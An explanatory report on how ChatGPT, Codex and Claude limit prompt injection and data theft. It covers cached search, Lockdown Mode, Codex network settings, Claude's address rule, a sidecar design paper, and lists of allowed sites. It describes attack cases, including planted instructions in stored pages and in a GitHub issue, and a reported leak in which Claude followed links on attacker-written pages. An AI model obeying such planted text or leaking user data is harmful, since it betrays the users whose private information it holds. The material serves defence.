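An agent that reads a copy OpenAI already holds doesn't need to send a request to the site. OpenAI offers this offline search to certain business, education, healthcare and government customers, and it is on by default for some regulated organisations. According to OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces*, ChatGPT then uses only pages in the company's index or cache (a store of saved copies) and can't retrieve any others.

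Reading stored copies of pages does more to stop data from leaking out than to keep hostile content from coming in. A misled model can write any address, and the attacker's server will still receive nothing. The agent also can't reach pages that OpenAI has never saved, which should exclude a page that an attacker has just put up for one victim. But a stored copy contains whatever was on the page when the crawler visited, including any planted instructions. It may even keep a hostile comment after the site has deleted it, since OpenAI doesn't promise to refresh any particular page on schedule.

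In *Indexed Web Search*, a blog post about Codex, Vaughan (2026) describes stored content as "pre-screened" and rates the injection risk as minimal. OpenAI makes a weaker claim, that stored results reduce exposure to arbitrary live content but users should still treat them as untrusted.

The main drawback of stored pages is that they go out of date. Classmethod's *The story about how Claude's Web Fetch tool doesn't necessarily return the latest information* describes a case with Anthropic's Claude, which also appears to use stored copies. Claude gave a Slack limit as 101 rows and 10,000 characters, while ChatGPT gave 201 rows and 20,000 characters, which Slack's documentation confirmed. Claude had linked to the correct page, but it repeated the old figures even after the writer switched models. Classmethod thought the most likely explanation was an old copy of the page. Checking that the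 link was official would not have caught the error.

OpenAI advises against using stored search for the latest information or for proof of what a page said at a given time, because the results may not show when the crawler saved them. Pages that block crawlers, require a login or depend heavily on scripts may be missing or incomplete. OpenAI suggests that users upload or paste such material. Users can then complete the task, but the model also receives any hostile text in the material.

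### Lockdown Mode

In February, OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) presented a stricter option for a small group of likely targets, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations. Lockdown Mode switches features off deterministically, so a planted instruction can't make the model use them. It was first available on the enterprise, education and healthcare plans, and in June OpenAI started extending it to personal accounts and small businesses.

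With Lockdown Mode on, ChatGPT reads only stored web pages. It can't use Deep Research or agent mode, fetch images from the web or download files for analysis. Users can't give network access to code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing space, but they can still upload files, generate images and use ChatGPT's memory.

Lockdown Mode mainly limits the data that ChatGPT sends out. It also removes some incoming material as a side effect. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* help page warns that a stored web page or an uploaded file can still contain planted instructions and cause a wrong answer. A stranger might still influence what ChatGPT tells the user, but should find it much harder to obtain the user's data.

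Connected apps are the largest remaining gap. On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live access to outside services and any app action that conflicts with its protections. In larger organisations, administrators decide which apps stay available. OpenAI advises them to avoid untrusted apps and not to let even trusted apps write anything an attacker might see. It considers reading through a trusted app less risky because reading changes nothing, but this ranking is about data theft. A trusted email app is still one of the more likely ways for hostile text to get in, because it delivers messages from strangers.

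According to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*, the mode removes most of what makes ChatGPT's agent and research features useful. People with personal accounts can switch it off for a single chat, which makes it more convenient, but the chat that needs live browsing may also be the one that contains private files. Lockdown Mode also doesn't affect network access in Codex, which users who turned it on for safety might not expect.

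### What Codex may fetch

Codex has separate controls for its web search tool and for the commands it runs, which can also download and send data. By default, the search tool uses stored results and the commands have no network access, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Vaughan describes an intermediate search setting, called "indexed", that OpenAI added in June.

| Codex setting | When it applies | What can come in | What can go out |
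|---|---|---|---|
| Stored web search | By default, for tasks on the user's computer | Results from OpenAI's index | No requests to the sites themselves |
| Indexed web search | If the user selects it | Live search results, and pages that OpenAI's server approves | Page requests only to approved addresses |
| Live web search | If the user selects it or gives Codex full access | Any public page | Requests to any site |
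| Commands without network access | By default | Nothing from the internet | Nothing to the internet |
| Commands with a list of allowed sites | If the user sets one up | Anything on those sites | Anything those sites accept |

The defaults are cautious, but a single setting, full access, removes the limits on commands, stops the requests for approval and switches web search from stored pages to live ones. Users who want commands to reach only one or two sites may not realize that, on their own computer, turning on network access allows connections to every site unless they also turn on the feature that enforces a list of allowed sites.

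OpenAI applies stricter settings to its own staff. In May, OpenAI (2026) published the Codex settings for its employees, who can't override them. They limit search to stored results, allow expected destinations, block some others and require approval before Codex contacts an unfamiliar site. The default is looser for developers who build their own agents. According to OpenAI's *Web search* documentation for its Agents service, the tool is off until a developer adds it. It then searches the live web unless the developer selects stored results or names up to 100 permitted sites. The difference may be because Codex usually has access to private code.

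### Claude's rule about addresses

According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, Claude may open only addresses that the user supplied or that came from earlier searches and fetches. It may not construct an address itself. The software around the model enforces this, so a planted instruction to add the user's private details to a link and open it will fail.

Claude's rule is more convenient than OpenAI's check when the user pastes a private link, which no public index would contain. But it is also less strict, because many of the addresses it permits come from pages written by strangers. Willison had hoped Anthropic would accept only addresses from the user's own messages, and was disappointed that it also accepted those from earlier fetches and other tools' results.

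In July, Willison (2026) reported that Ayush Paul had found a hole in the version of this rule that protects ordinary Claude chats, which can access memories of a user's past conversations. Claude could also follow links on pages it had already fetched, so an attacker who wrote one of those pages had some control over where Claude went next. Paul used this to make Claude leak private information.

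Like OpenAI's check, Anthropic's rule limits what the agent can send out but doesn't screen the content of pages, so a search can still return a hostile page. Anthropic warns developers that the tool creates a risk of data theft wherever Claude handles untrusted input alongside sensitive data, and advises them to use it only in trusted environments or with non-sensitive data.

### Why incoming text is harder to filter

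*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) gives a general reason for starting with outgoing traffic. In its proposed design, a separate program called a sidecar runs beside each agent and intercepts every outgoing request, message and tool call. The sidecar can allow each item, remove part of it, block it or ask a person. It takes its rules from a system that the agent cannot reach.

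The researchers draw on the end-to-end argument, an old principle of network design that a job belongs at a network's endpoints only if the endpoints can do it completely. An agent is an endpoint, but it can't be relied on to block its own leaks once an attacker has manipulated it. A sidecar can be relied on to block them because all the agent's outgoing traffic passes through it.

Fixed rules can block unapproved destinations, but they can't prevent an agent from sending too much information to an approved one. For example, a health app may properly receive a user's medical details, but a restaurant's booking service should not. In these cases, the sidecar's decision also depends on the task, the recipient and the kind of information.

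Tran and colleagues consider incoming traffic "much harder", because the sidecar would need the sender's help. A hostile sender can avoid any channel that allows inspection. The facts needed for a decision, such as who wrote a message and why, would also have to come from the sender, who can withhold or fake them. With outgoing traffic, the organisation already holds the data and knows the task. The researchers suggest that senders could instead attach verifiable labels in a format agreed beforehand. That might work between business partners, but someone who publishes an ordinary web page has little reason to take part.

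The paper presents a design but no experiment, and the researchers acknowledge that its handling of outgoing data also has gaps. A manipulated agent may get a leak approved by giving the sidecar a misleading account of the task. The sidecar also cannot control what an outside service does with data after receiving it.

### Allowed sites with strangers' text on them

An agent's owner can restrict the agent to a list of allowed sites, which requires neither inspecting incoming text nor cooperation from senders. Sites not on the list can't supply text to the agent or receive data from it. However, the sites most useful to programmers consist largely of other people's contributions, which may include malicious text.

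The cloud version of Codex runs setup scripts with full internet access, then turns the internet off before the agent starts. Users who turn it back on can choose a ready-made list of allowed sites, which OpenAI's *Agent internet access* calls "Common dependencies". It has about 70 entries, including GitHub, GitLab and the main public libraries of JavaScript and Python packages, where anyone can publish. OpenAI's example of an attack is a GitHub issue containing a command that sends details of the user's latest code change to an outsider. The list would let the agent read that issue, but it should block the agent from sending the details unless the outsider's server is also on the list.

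PromptArmor's *Configuring Codex securely across every platform and use case* warns that the "Common dependencies" list of allowed sites also includes several ways for data to leave, and that researchers have demonstrated thefts that still work. Users can also restrict Codex to the types of request meant for reading, which blocks ordinary uploads. However, OpenAI's account of links explains that a request to read a page can carry private data in its address.

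OpenAI also lets users start from an empty list and add only the sites a project needs. It says finding the right sites may take trial and error, and a missing entry can break a task partway through. A list of domains also can't limit a site to content from certain authors, as GitHub's own server can.

If Codex needs the internet only for software packages, setup scripts can download them before the model starts work, and the agent can then run offline. Codex also removes the passwords and keys used in setup before the agent starts. The packages' documentation may still contain hostile text, but the agent has no connection through which to send anything. This doesn't help when the agent has to follow a bug discussion on a public site, because it must read what strangers are writing there while it works.
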